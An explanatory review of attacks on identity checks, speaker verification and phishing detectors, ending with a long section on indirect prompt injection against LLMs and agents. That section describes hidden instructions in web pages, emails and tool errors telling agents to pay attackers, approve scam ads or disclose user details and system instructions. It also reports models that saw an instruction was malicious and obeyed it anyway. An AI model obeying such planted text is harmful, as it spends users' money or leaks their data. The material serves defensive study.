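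A second series in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" in advance for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met every threshold in the face match. The document step went much worse. Of seven systems, one met the target for catching fakes and a different one met the target for accepting real documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. A weak document step undermines the others because an attacker whose forged card carries their own portrait can pass both the liveness check and the face match with a live selfie.

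For liveness, the rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight passive systems stayed within the limit on refusing genuine users, but only one passive system and three active ones met the threshold for stopping attacks. The passive one, from the US company Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from the French company Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks and refused 4.8% of genuine users. Another active system missed no attacks but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the limit of 5%.

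Paravision (2026) presented its result as a sign that passive checks are no longer the weaker option. The result is good evidence for Paravision's own product but weak evidence for passive checks in general, because the other 11 passive systems failed the security threshold.

The effect of these error rates depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a service runs 100,000 checks, one in 1,000 of them an attack, and its software misses 1.7% of attacks and refuses 0.5% of genuine users. It would stop 98 attackers and refuse about 500 genuine people, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. If one check in 20 were an attack, more than 90% of refusals would be correct. An operator therefore needs to know the rate of fraud to decide how to treat a person the software has refused.

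### Poor light and unsupervised selfies

In the first series, staff supervised the selfies for the passive systems, and the light was good. Real users are often alone and sometimes in a dim room. Howard and colleagues, including a Homeland Security researcher, tested how much these differences matter. In September 2024, they photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive liveness products.

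The vendors had set their products to refuse 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a product as acceptable if it refused fewer than 3% of them on each of the three phones. A picture that a product failed to process counted as a refusal.

| Conditions | Acceptable products | Average refusal rate | Median refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Office light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
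| Low light, staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. One product refused nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22. A vendor that had tested it only on the Samsung would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of the conditions from differences between products and phones. These effects are expressed as changes in the odds of a refusal, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the refusal rate. Low light multiplied the odds by about four, and automatic capture roughly doubled them. A typical product that refused 1.4% of users in office light would refuse 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

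The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether low light also makes fakes harder to detect. An operator who relaxes the threshold to stop refusing people in dim rooms will let more attacks through, but measuring how many more would require another test.

### Testing for injected video

A product that stops every mask and photograph can still accept injected video, which is fed into the system in place of the camera's signal. A liveness check can look for traces that paper, screens and masks leave in a picture, such as the edge of a printed photograph. Injected video may have none of these traces, because no false object was in front of the camera. To detect it, a service needs evidence that the signal came from a real camera. An active check, which asks the person to make a movement, makes the attack harder because the false video has to show that movement, but it does not establish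 where the video came from.

NIST left injection attacks out of its test, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover them. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports an argument from Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, a French company involved in the standards work, that good results on presentation attacks may encourage injection. The best liveness checks easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, so attackers look for a way around the camera. To take invented figures, if a presentation attack succeeds 1% of the time and an injection attack 40% of the time, an attacker who can do both succeeds at least 40% of the time.

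*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), fills part of the gap. It defines injection attacks and the tools used for them, and gives guidance on detecting them, reducing the risk and planning a test. As with the ISO standard, the evaluation includes genuine users, so a product cannot do well by refusing everyone.

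CEN approved the specification provisionally in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a review after two to consider making it a full European standard. A 2026 edition is already on sale. The specification does not cover how to evaluate cryptographic protections such as secure chips, which could help prove that a picture came from a particular camera. A product that passes may therefore still have weaknesses in those protections.

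*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* explains that the European rules for proving identity to trust services, which issue things like electronic signatures, require independent testing of injection detection under the CEN/TS 18099 specification. The paper investigates an additional defence that uses the phone's motion sensors to check whether someone was really holding it to take a selfie. Its tests used stand-ins for attacks, and the researchers note that they were not a full evaluation under the specification.

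### Cloned voices

Some telephone services check identity by voice. In speaker verification, the customer first records a sample. A neural network turns the sample into a list of numbers that represents the voice, and does the same with each later call. The software then measures how closely the two lists, u and v, point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

where u · v multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists. The caller passes if the similarity is above a threshold. A cloned voice is designed to score highly on exactly this measure, so services need a second program that judges whether the speech is natural. It has the same role as a liveness check for faces.

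The main public test of programs that detect fake voices is a series of challenges called ASVspoof. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe the fifth and latest in *ASVspoof 5*. It uses recordings of about 1,900 speakers made on many devices, whereas earlier editions used studio recordings of about 100 people. The fakes come from 32 attack methods, 16 of which appear only in the final evaluation, so a team cannot succeed just by learning to recognise the methods in its training data.

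The organisers also made the fakes harder to detect. One group of volunteers built speech generators, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group cloned other people's voices, tested the clones on the stand-ins and adjusted their generators to fool them more often. In some cases, the organisers then added computed alterations, the audio equivalent of the stickers on stop signs. These are transfer attacks on the systems that the competing teams would submit.

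The challenge had two tracks. In one, teams only had to separate real speech from fake, as a social media company might. In the other, they had to verify a speaker while resisting fakes that enter a telephone line without passing through a microphone. The second track is therefore closer to video injection than to holding a recording up to a phone.

The organisers supplied an ordinary speaker verification system. When the only impostors were other people speaking naturally, its equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one threshold it accepted 5% of impostors and refused 5% of genuine speakers. The rate was much higher for cloned voices. Even the least effective cloning method became more dangerous once the organisers added computed alterations.

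For the first track, the organisers ranked detectors by a cost:

cost = β × (share of real speech refused) + (share of fakes accepted)

The score used here to rank fake-speech detectors is β times the share of real speech refused, plus the share of fakes accepted. Lower scores are better. The value of β is based on the assumptions that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as refusing real speech and that 5% of recordings are fake. Real speech is then 19 times as common as fake speech, so β = 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9. A detector that refuses 2% of real speech and accepts 6% of fakes scores 0.098, while one that refuses 6% and accepts 2% scores 0.134. This ranking depends on the assumed rate of fraud. If half of all recordings were fake, β would be 0.1 and the second detector would rank first, with a score of 0.026 against 0.062.

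The official score also uses the best possible threshold for each detector, which the organisers find using the correct answers. A bank has to choose its threshold before it knows which calls are fake. Wang, Delgado and colleagues therefore calculated a second score at a threshold fixed in advance, though teams did not have to design their detectors' outputs for it.

The organisers' later results paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, covers 53 teams. Many of their systems performed well, and much better than the organisers' own, but performance fell when the fakes included computed alterations or the audio had been compressed by neural networks. Compression also affects honest callers' audio, so a detector can become less accurate even when nobody is attacking it.

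*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) warns that the organisers have not fully disclosed how they made the attacks, which makes the results harder to reproduce, and that crowdsourced recordings can be mislabelled. All the speech is in English and comes from a public collection of audiobooks. This gives detectors long, fluent passages to work with, while a bank may have to judge a caller from a few words on a noisy line.

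## Phishing pages that slip past machine-learning detectors

A phishing page is a fake web page, often a copy of a well-known company's login page, that tricks visitors into entering a password or card number. Browsers and security companies use automatic detectors to block these pages before anyone sees them, so a phishing page has to fool both the detector and the visitor.

### What a detector examines

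The simplest defence is a blocklist of known phishing addresses. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain that blocklists almost never block an honest page but cannot recognise a new phishing page. Machine-learning detectors try to fill that gap with four kinds of evidence:

- the page's address
- its code, including links and login forms
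- the rendered image, which is the page as it appears on screen
- the company logo within that image

Many recent detectors compare images. They keep a reference list of brands, with each company's logos or page designs and its genuine web addresses. If s(x, b) is the similarity between page x and brand b, and τ is a threshold, then a typical detector works like this:

flag x if s(x, b) ≥ τ for some brand b and the address of x does not belong to b

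Draganovic and colleagues describe a commercial detector with two thresholds. It blocks pages that score above the higher threshold and treats pages below the lower one as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for staff to check by hand, and the company uses them to improve the detector.

### Why false alarms must be rare

As with identity checks where fraud is rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrong warnings, because nearly all the pages people open are legitimate. Suppose one page in 1,000 is a phishing page and a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate pages. Of 100,000 pages, 100 would be phishing and 99,900 legitimate. The detector would raise 999 false alarms, about ten for each phishing page.

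If π is the share of pages that are phishing, t the share of phishing pages the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are correct = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to the same 100,000 pages, for a detector that catches 90 of the 100 phishing pages.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
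| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Laboratory tests can understate the share of a detector's warnings that are false, because they often use equal numbers of phishing and honest pages. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on an equal mix. It caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of honest ones, which they describe as comparable to the state of the art. At those rates, 96% of its warnings would be correct if half of all pages were phishing, but only about 2% would be if one page in 1,000 were.

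To limit false alarms, operators choose strict thresholds, which let more phishing pages through. Researchers often lack the data to judge this trade-off. *SoK: PHILTER* (Alam, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 academic detectors and found that many could raise more false alarms in use than in tests, because their developers had tested them on too narrow a range of legitimate pages.

### Pages that troubled a commercial detector

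In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined whether criminals use the computed attacks that researchers study. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none they could trace to an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector.

In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Draganovic and colleagues call these pages "evasions". The figure counts pages near the detector's threshold, so it is not a miss rate, and calculating a rate would also require the total number of phishing pages the detector processed.

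The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. That can happen without any attempt to fool the software, for example when a criminal copies a page design new to the detector. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and released screenshots of 100 pages. Two researchers examined each page and tried to infer what had confused the detector.

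According to counts that Yuan and colleagues reprint, 25 of the 100 pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurry logo and 20 used cropping. Smaller groups had a stretched logo, a patterned background or no logo. The counts add up to 147 because some pages had more than one change. Apruzzese and colleagues describe these as low-effort tactics known for decades, and found no sign of computed changes.

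### The argument that attackers prefer cheap changes

Many computed attacks choose their changes using a gradient, which shows how a model's output would respond to a small change in each input value. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* argues that criminals do not work this way, on the economic grounds that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works.

In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past detectors they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about the time it takes.

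Real systems can also withhold the feedback that attackers need to compute an attack. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it, or even that a model was involved.

The 100 pages are weaker evidence for the claim than they appear, partly because the company queued a page for expert review only if its score was near the threshold. If a computed change worked very well, the page would score low enough for the detector to classify it as harmless, and no expert would see it.

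The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they could have missed computed changes too small to see. Yuan and colleagues, who reused the pages, point out that only the attackers know what they intended, and that nobody can confirm what confused the detector without access to it. A blurry logo, for example, may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. The data came from one company in one month. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

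The claim has since spread to other areas of security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others instead of new observations of attackers.

Even if the claim is true, attackers could still search for weaknesses automatically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could compute an input without gradients, by making random changes to a file, keeping whichever worked best and repeating the process.

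Some attackers can access the model. Chrome's phishing classifier is built into the browser, and *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* describes how researchers worked out its design from the source code and by reverse engineering. A criminal with similar skills could do the same.

The economic argument also depends on current defences. Suppose a cheap change gets a page past the detector with probability p₁ and a computed change does so with probability p₂. If the computed change costs c more and each page that gets through earns the attacker V, it is worth computing when

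(p₂ − p₁) × V > c

If simple changes to a phishing page work 60% of the time and computed changes work 80%, computed changes get 20 more pages in every 100 past the detector. If the company blocks enough simple changes to cut their success rate to 10%, and computed changes still work 80% of the time, the difference rises to 70 pages. Blocking the tricks criminals use today could therefore give them a reason to adopt the computed changes they now ignore.

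On the poster, Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of Sophos AI, who argued that the expense comes from building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not from computing an adversarial example. If someone sold such a tool, other criminals could use computed changes without understanding them.

### Published accuracy and real pages

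In a much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven image-based detectors on real phishing pages. Their test set contained 451,514 pages, imitating 270 brands, that security companies and others had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They retrained the detectors with the same brand information so that none benefited from a better reference list.

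All seven detectors did worse than their developers had reported, and the researchers put the overall drop at 20.7%. In a comparison of six, the detectors missed an average of 38.6% of pages that imitated brands on their own lists.

The next table shows how all seven performed on a smaller sample of 4,190 phishing pages, one from each group of similar pages. It also gives their false-alarm rates on 2,500 copies of popular legitimate websites.

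| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Honest pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PhishZoo | 76.1% | 93.9% |
| Involution | 60.6% | 4.0% |
| Phishpedia | 57.2% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | 49.1% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 27.4% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish | 22.0% | 0% |

PhishZoo caught the most phishing pages but also flagged nearly every legitimate one, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. It named the right brand for fewer than 10% of the phishing pages it caught. Involution looks far better, but if one page in 1,000 were phishing, it would still raise about 65 false alarms for each phishing page it caught.

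The two detectors with no false alarms make extra checks before they flag a page. PhishIntention, for example, looks for a place to enter a password or other credentials. The checks prevent false alarms but also make the detectors miss phishing pages.

Their 0% false-positive rate does not prove that they are ready for use, because the 2,500 legitimate pages are monthly copies of only 100 websites, and many are nearly identical. In a separate test on genuine pages from 110 brands that phishers imitate, PhishIntention and DynaPhish each wrongly flagged three. PhishIntention made its errors because its list omitted some of the companies' real addresses.

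Much of the decline on real pages also came from gaps in the reference list rather than clever attacks, and an attacker can benefit from these gaps without knowing they exist. When Ji and colleagues added newer versions of logos to the list, Phishpedia's detection rate for listed brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. When they included brands missing from the list in the test, the rate fell to 70.5%.

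The test set has its own biases. The researchers' crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, could open only 6.1 million of 15.7 million reported addresses. They also left out groups with 20 or fewer similar screenshots and took at most 1,000 pages from any group. The results therefore do not show what share of phishing visits a detector would stop, and they may provide little evidence about rare pages aimed at a few victims.

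Ji and colleagues then reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four that rely on logos, between 24% and 65% of the missed pages had a logo that closely resembled the real one. The rest had visible differences, such as changed colours, added text or an outdated logo.

In 206 of Phishpedia's failures, the software found the right logo, the logo looked genuine and the page passed the other checks. Of these pages, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the detection threshold of 0.83. The researchers suggest that this could indicate deliberate manipulation. But every missed page of this kind must score below the threshold, and a slightly imperfect copy would naturally score near it, so the scores are not enough to tell whether a change was computed or careless.

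Their next experiment is more relevant to the choice between low-effort and computed changes. They altered the logos on images of the 110 brands' pages and paired the images with lookalike addresses. The table shows the share of these fake pages that two detectors caught.

| Detector | Original logo | Visible changes | Computed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 67.7% | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| PhishIntention | 23.9% | 18.6% | 21.0% |

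On average, visible changes reduced detection more than computed ones did, which supports the argument that criminals have little reason to use computed ones. But the most effective kind of visible change cut Phishpedia's detection rate to 11.4%, while several others hardly affected it. The computed changes were also designed to be subtle, so an attacker who did not need them to be invisible might achieve more.

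### Deceiving the visitor as well

A change that fools the detector may also make a page less convincing to people. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people in the United States. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw pages that had evaded a detector. Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the evasive pages from the commercial detector's queue.

The evasive pages thus fooled people 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary ones. If these rates held in use, and q₀ and q₁ were the chances of an ordinary and an altered page getting past the detector, altering the page would pay when

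q₁ × 37% > q₀ × 49%

The change would be worthwhile only if it raised the page's chance of getting past the detector by about a third or more. An increase from 30% to 45% would be enough, but one from 30% to 35% would not.

Yuan and colleagues also made evasive pages in the laboratory. People recognised 85% of the pages with added spelling mistakes as phishing, but only 50% to 56% of those with other changes, so a large change, such as a replaced background, does not always arouse suspicion.

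Those participants knew they were looking for phishing and saw no web addresses, so the percentages may differ in ordinary browsing. Draganovic and colleagues, by contrast, did not tell their 126 participants what the study was about. Some pages that had evaded the commercial detector fooled most of them, including IT experts, while others fooled few. The researchers suggest that companies first fix the errors that let the most convincing pages through.

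### Pages that detectors never receive

A phishing site can also avoid analysis by showing its fake page only to likely victims. Many detectors depend on crawlers to fetch the pages they classify. A site that uses cloaking recognises a crawler and sends it to a harmless page, so the detector never receives the fake one. Favoretti, Dantas and Pereira argue in *Inside the Phishing Reel* that this limits the practical benefit of more accurate classifiers.

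In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied phishing messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months. All of the messages had passed every security layer in place. To analyse them, the researchers had to build their own system for overcoming cloaking. The collection includes only messages that a recipient recognised as phishing, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

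### Detectors built on language models

Some newer detectors use LLMs to interpret a page. They may identify the brand in one step, decide whether the page asks for credentials in another, and then combine the answers with evidence such as its web address. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) reports that text placed on a page to influence the LLM can mislead these detectors, including on real phishing pages that the researchers altered.

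A phishing page can get through even when the final classifier works as designed, if an earlier step names the wrong brand or returns an answer in the wrong format. PhishIntention does not use an LLM but has a similar weakness. If it wrongly decides that a page does not ask for credentials, it can fail to flag the page, however closely the logo matches.

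## Hidden instructions in web pages and manuscripts

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an LLM reads. It can mislead LLM-based phishing detectors and affect chatbots that search the web, software that screens job applications and programs that help review scientific papers. Researchers have found such instructions on thousands of web pages. Site owners wrote most of them, often to stop AI companies from reusing their content.

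### Why a model follows text it was given to read

When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). The model produces its answer from the whole sequence. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, points out that nothing in the sequence marks any part as the developer's instructions.

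Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A database, for instance, can store a customer's name without running it as a command. An LLM has no such barrier, because it infers each sentence's purpose from wording and context. Ignoring every instruction in a document would not work, since a user may want the model to follow the instructions on a form to fill it in.

Developers can label web text as untrusted and train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) that such training reduces known attacks to some extent. But training does not guarantee that the model will respect the label. Gavish writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and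 then left alone.

Text that people cannot see may still reach the model. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from human readers. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary text. The software that extracts a page's text ignores the styling that hides some of it in a browser. A visitor would have seen a subscription price of £52, while the model received that price and an instruction to say that the service was free.

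### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Most research on indirect prompt injection tests whether it can work. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) investigated how often it appears on real websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

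The researchers searched web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases, so the researchers checked the matches, judging similar ones in groups. They found that 12,075 were instructions aimed at an AI system. These instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on only 285 hosts.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying what the instructions contain, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers searched for pages that matched their phrases.

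Many sites used nearly the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, which suggests that their owners copied it from one source or use the same software. The researchers found no evidence of coordination.

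Visitors would see very few of these instructions. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the code and HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. Headers alone contained more than half of the total. The remaining 4,608 instructions were in the body of the page, where visitors might have seen them. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 instructions that styling hid from view and 236 that were visible. Most of the rest had disappeared.

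Hidden text is not strong evidence of bad intent, because a site owner who wants to address only machines has no reason to show the message to people, and a header is a natural place for it. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

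| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

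Hidden instructions meant to improve a reputation include requests to recommend a product, cite a page as the best source, or write only positive reviews. Another 48 promote a job candidate to hiring software. Bot detection usually works by asking any AI system that fills in a form to include a particular phrase that a human applicant would have no reason to write.

The researchers class disruptive instructions as offensive and protective ones as defensive, but most hosts carried both. Of the 2,042 hosts in the collection, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. An owner who objects to AI companies copying a site may well try to spoil the copy with nonsense.

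The data on who placed the instructions support this reading. Site operators had put 78.4% of them in their own content. Another 20.1% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. Text planted by an outsider on somebody else's website is therefore uncommon in this collection. But an operator can also be a criminal, for example when the whole site is a scam.

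A hidden instruction can succeed without harming the person using the AI system. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but LLM-based agents do not always comply. If a hidden instruction makes such an agent stop copying a page, the site's owner has enforced a preference that the agent's operator ignored.

### How often models obeyed

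To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 with different wording and one page containing each. They gave 13 models each page in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They checked by hand whether the model had followed the hidden instruction instead of summarizing the page, and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Run failed | Pointed out the instruction |
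|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| 3 large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 2 closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Anyone can download the weights of the open models, while those of the closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, are private. In six runs, the model recognised the instruction as malicious and obeyed it anyway.

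Models followed the instruction most often, 3.9% of the time, when the researchers had reduced the page to plain text. The rate was 1.1% for the page's HTML code, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% for the full server response, including headers. Plain text lacks the code and structure that can show a sentence is hidden or not part of the article, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

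On plain text, small models obeyed 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed models obeyed only five times in all, so all five cases must have involved plain text. Their overall rate of 0.6% combines 2.5% on plain text with zero on the other formats.

Failed runs make the longer formats look safer than they are, but they explain little of the gap with plain text. HTML and full server responses were too long for some models, and 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of full-response runs produced an error. Among completed runs, models followed the hidden instructions about 1.4% of the time on HTML and 0.3% on full responses, still well below the rate for plain text.

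The plain-text rate may also be too low. Conversion to plain text removes headers. It usually removes comments too, as Saxton's page showed. If some of the 100 instructions were in headers or removed comments, the model could not have obeyed them because it never received them.

This test counted each wording once, however many websites used it, so the results do not give the rate at which a model would obey instructions on pages it happened to visit. As a rough estimate, if one page in 124,000 contains an instruction and a model obeys 0.6% of them, it would obey one for about every 20 million randomly chosen pages it reads. That is negligible for one person, but a company that processes a billion pages could expect about 50 cases. The risk for a particular user may be much higher, because an attacker can try to draw AI agents to a page instead of waiting for them to visit by chance.

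### What a keyword search and a summary cannot measure

A search for known phrases finds only attacks that resemble earlier ones. Khodayari and colleagues note that their search could miss instructions in other languages, disguised wording and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out much of the content behind logins, including most social media. A site can use cloaking, as phishing sites do, to show an instruction to certain AI agents while hiding it from the archive's crawler.

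The search method also affects which kinds of instructions appear in the collection. The researchers report that 99% of the instructions openly try to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases express exactly that, so subtler instructions had little chance of being included. The 99% figure therefore applies only to attacks this search could find, and the total of 15,387 is a minimum.

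The summarising test can understate the danger for a different reason. A summariser that obeys a hidden instruction writes a bad summary, which its user may notice. An AI agent can send messages, run code or spend money, so the same mistake could cause a loss before anyone sees it. An agent may also read many pages during one task. If it read ten pages with hidden instructions and had an independent 2.5% chance of obeying each, it would have about a 22% chance of obeying at least one.

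Agents might follow injected instructions more or less often than bare models do. Some agents ask for approval before they make a payment, and some have filters that a bare model lacks. Khodayari and colleagues did not measure the effect of these safeguards or whether an injected sentence affects an agent's later actions. Most of the instructions they tested were fixed texts not aimed at a particular model, so an attacker who adapts to the target, as in the competitions that test AI agents, could succeed more often.

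### Two industry searches

Google described a search of the same archive in *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. Its researchers looked for common phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

The remaining instructions included pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests to add useful context to a summary. Some were meant to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. The researchers also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files. These were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

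Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. But its report doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be small, for example from 25 to 33. Changes in which pages the archive collected could explain part of an increase that small.

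Unit 42 used data from its parent company's security products and emphasised more serious attempts. In December 2025, it found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. The scammers included 24 versions of this text, hidden or worded in different ways, so that one might work if a filter caught the others.

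Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI advertisement review, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. The evidence shows that scammers tried to defeat such a system, but not which one they had in mind or whether any AI reviewer ever read the page.

Other pages that Unit 42 found contained instructions to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a payment account. The team has little information about which instructions work, so it rates severity by what each would do if it did. A one-line request to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no AI system with access to a database is likely to read it. Of the purposes in the team's data, 14.2% were data destruction and 28.6% were irrelevant output.

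The two collections also differ in how often people could see the instructions. Unit 42 found plain visible text in 37.8% of its cases, while Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible instructions among more than 15,000. Half of the academic collection consists of headers, which a security product looking for dangerous pages may treat differently. Neither figure reliably estimates the share across the whole web.

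Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint's researchers thought shared wording across several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues saw similar repetition but were more cautious, since people can copy a sentence without working together.

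### Attempts and confirmed harm in late 2026

Later reports describe attackers with clearer plans for making money. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler published an analysis of two campaigns. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first raised their websites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

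One site posing as software documentation contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly to fix an error, by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler built its own agent and ran it against the site with 26 different models, four of which (15%) made the payment. This shows that the attack can succeed all the way through to the harmful action, which a test where the model only summarises a page cannot show. The 15% figure is not an estimate of the share of agents in use that would pay, because it doesn't account for how many people use each model or what safeguards their products have.

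The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text presented it as genuine. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly judged the site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made this mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real website. Like the reference lists of phishing detectors, such a comparison helps only with brands that someone has included.

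Email is a more direct route for attackers because they can choose who receives the instruction. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The messages, mostly addressed to financial controllers, impersonated the recipients' own executives and carried false invoices for about $88,000. Besides this familiar kind of fraud, they contained invisible text addressed to any AI agent that summarised or acted on email, so the attackers could profit by fooling either the person or the agent.

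In December 2026, the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, an established Chinese cloud provider, returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to supply details such as the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the agent's own operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A developer noticed the messages after about an hour of normal use and supplied nothing.

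Alibaba Cloud said the messages were a security measure triggered by a high rate of automated requests, and that it would stop sending such prompts. The developer found that even a single request could trigger one. The company has not said whether it received any data, and there is no evidence that any agent sent any. Like many instructions on web pages, these came from an operator trying to control automated visitors, but they asked for private information that the service did not need.

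None of these reports identifies a victim who lost money or data. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers an August 2026 list of LLM security risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone.

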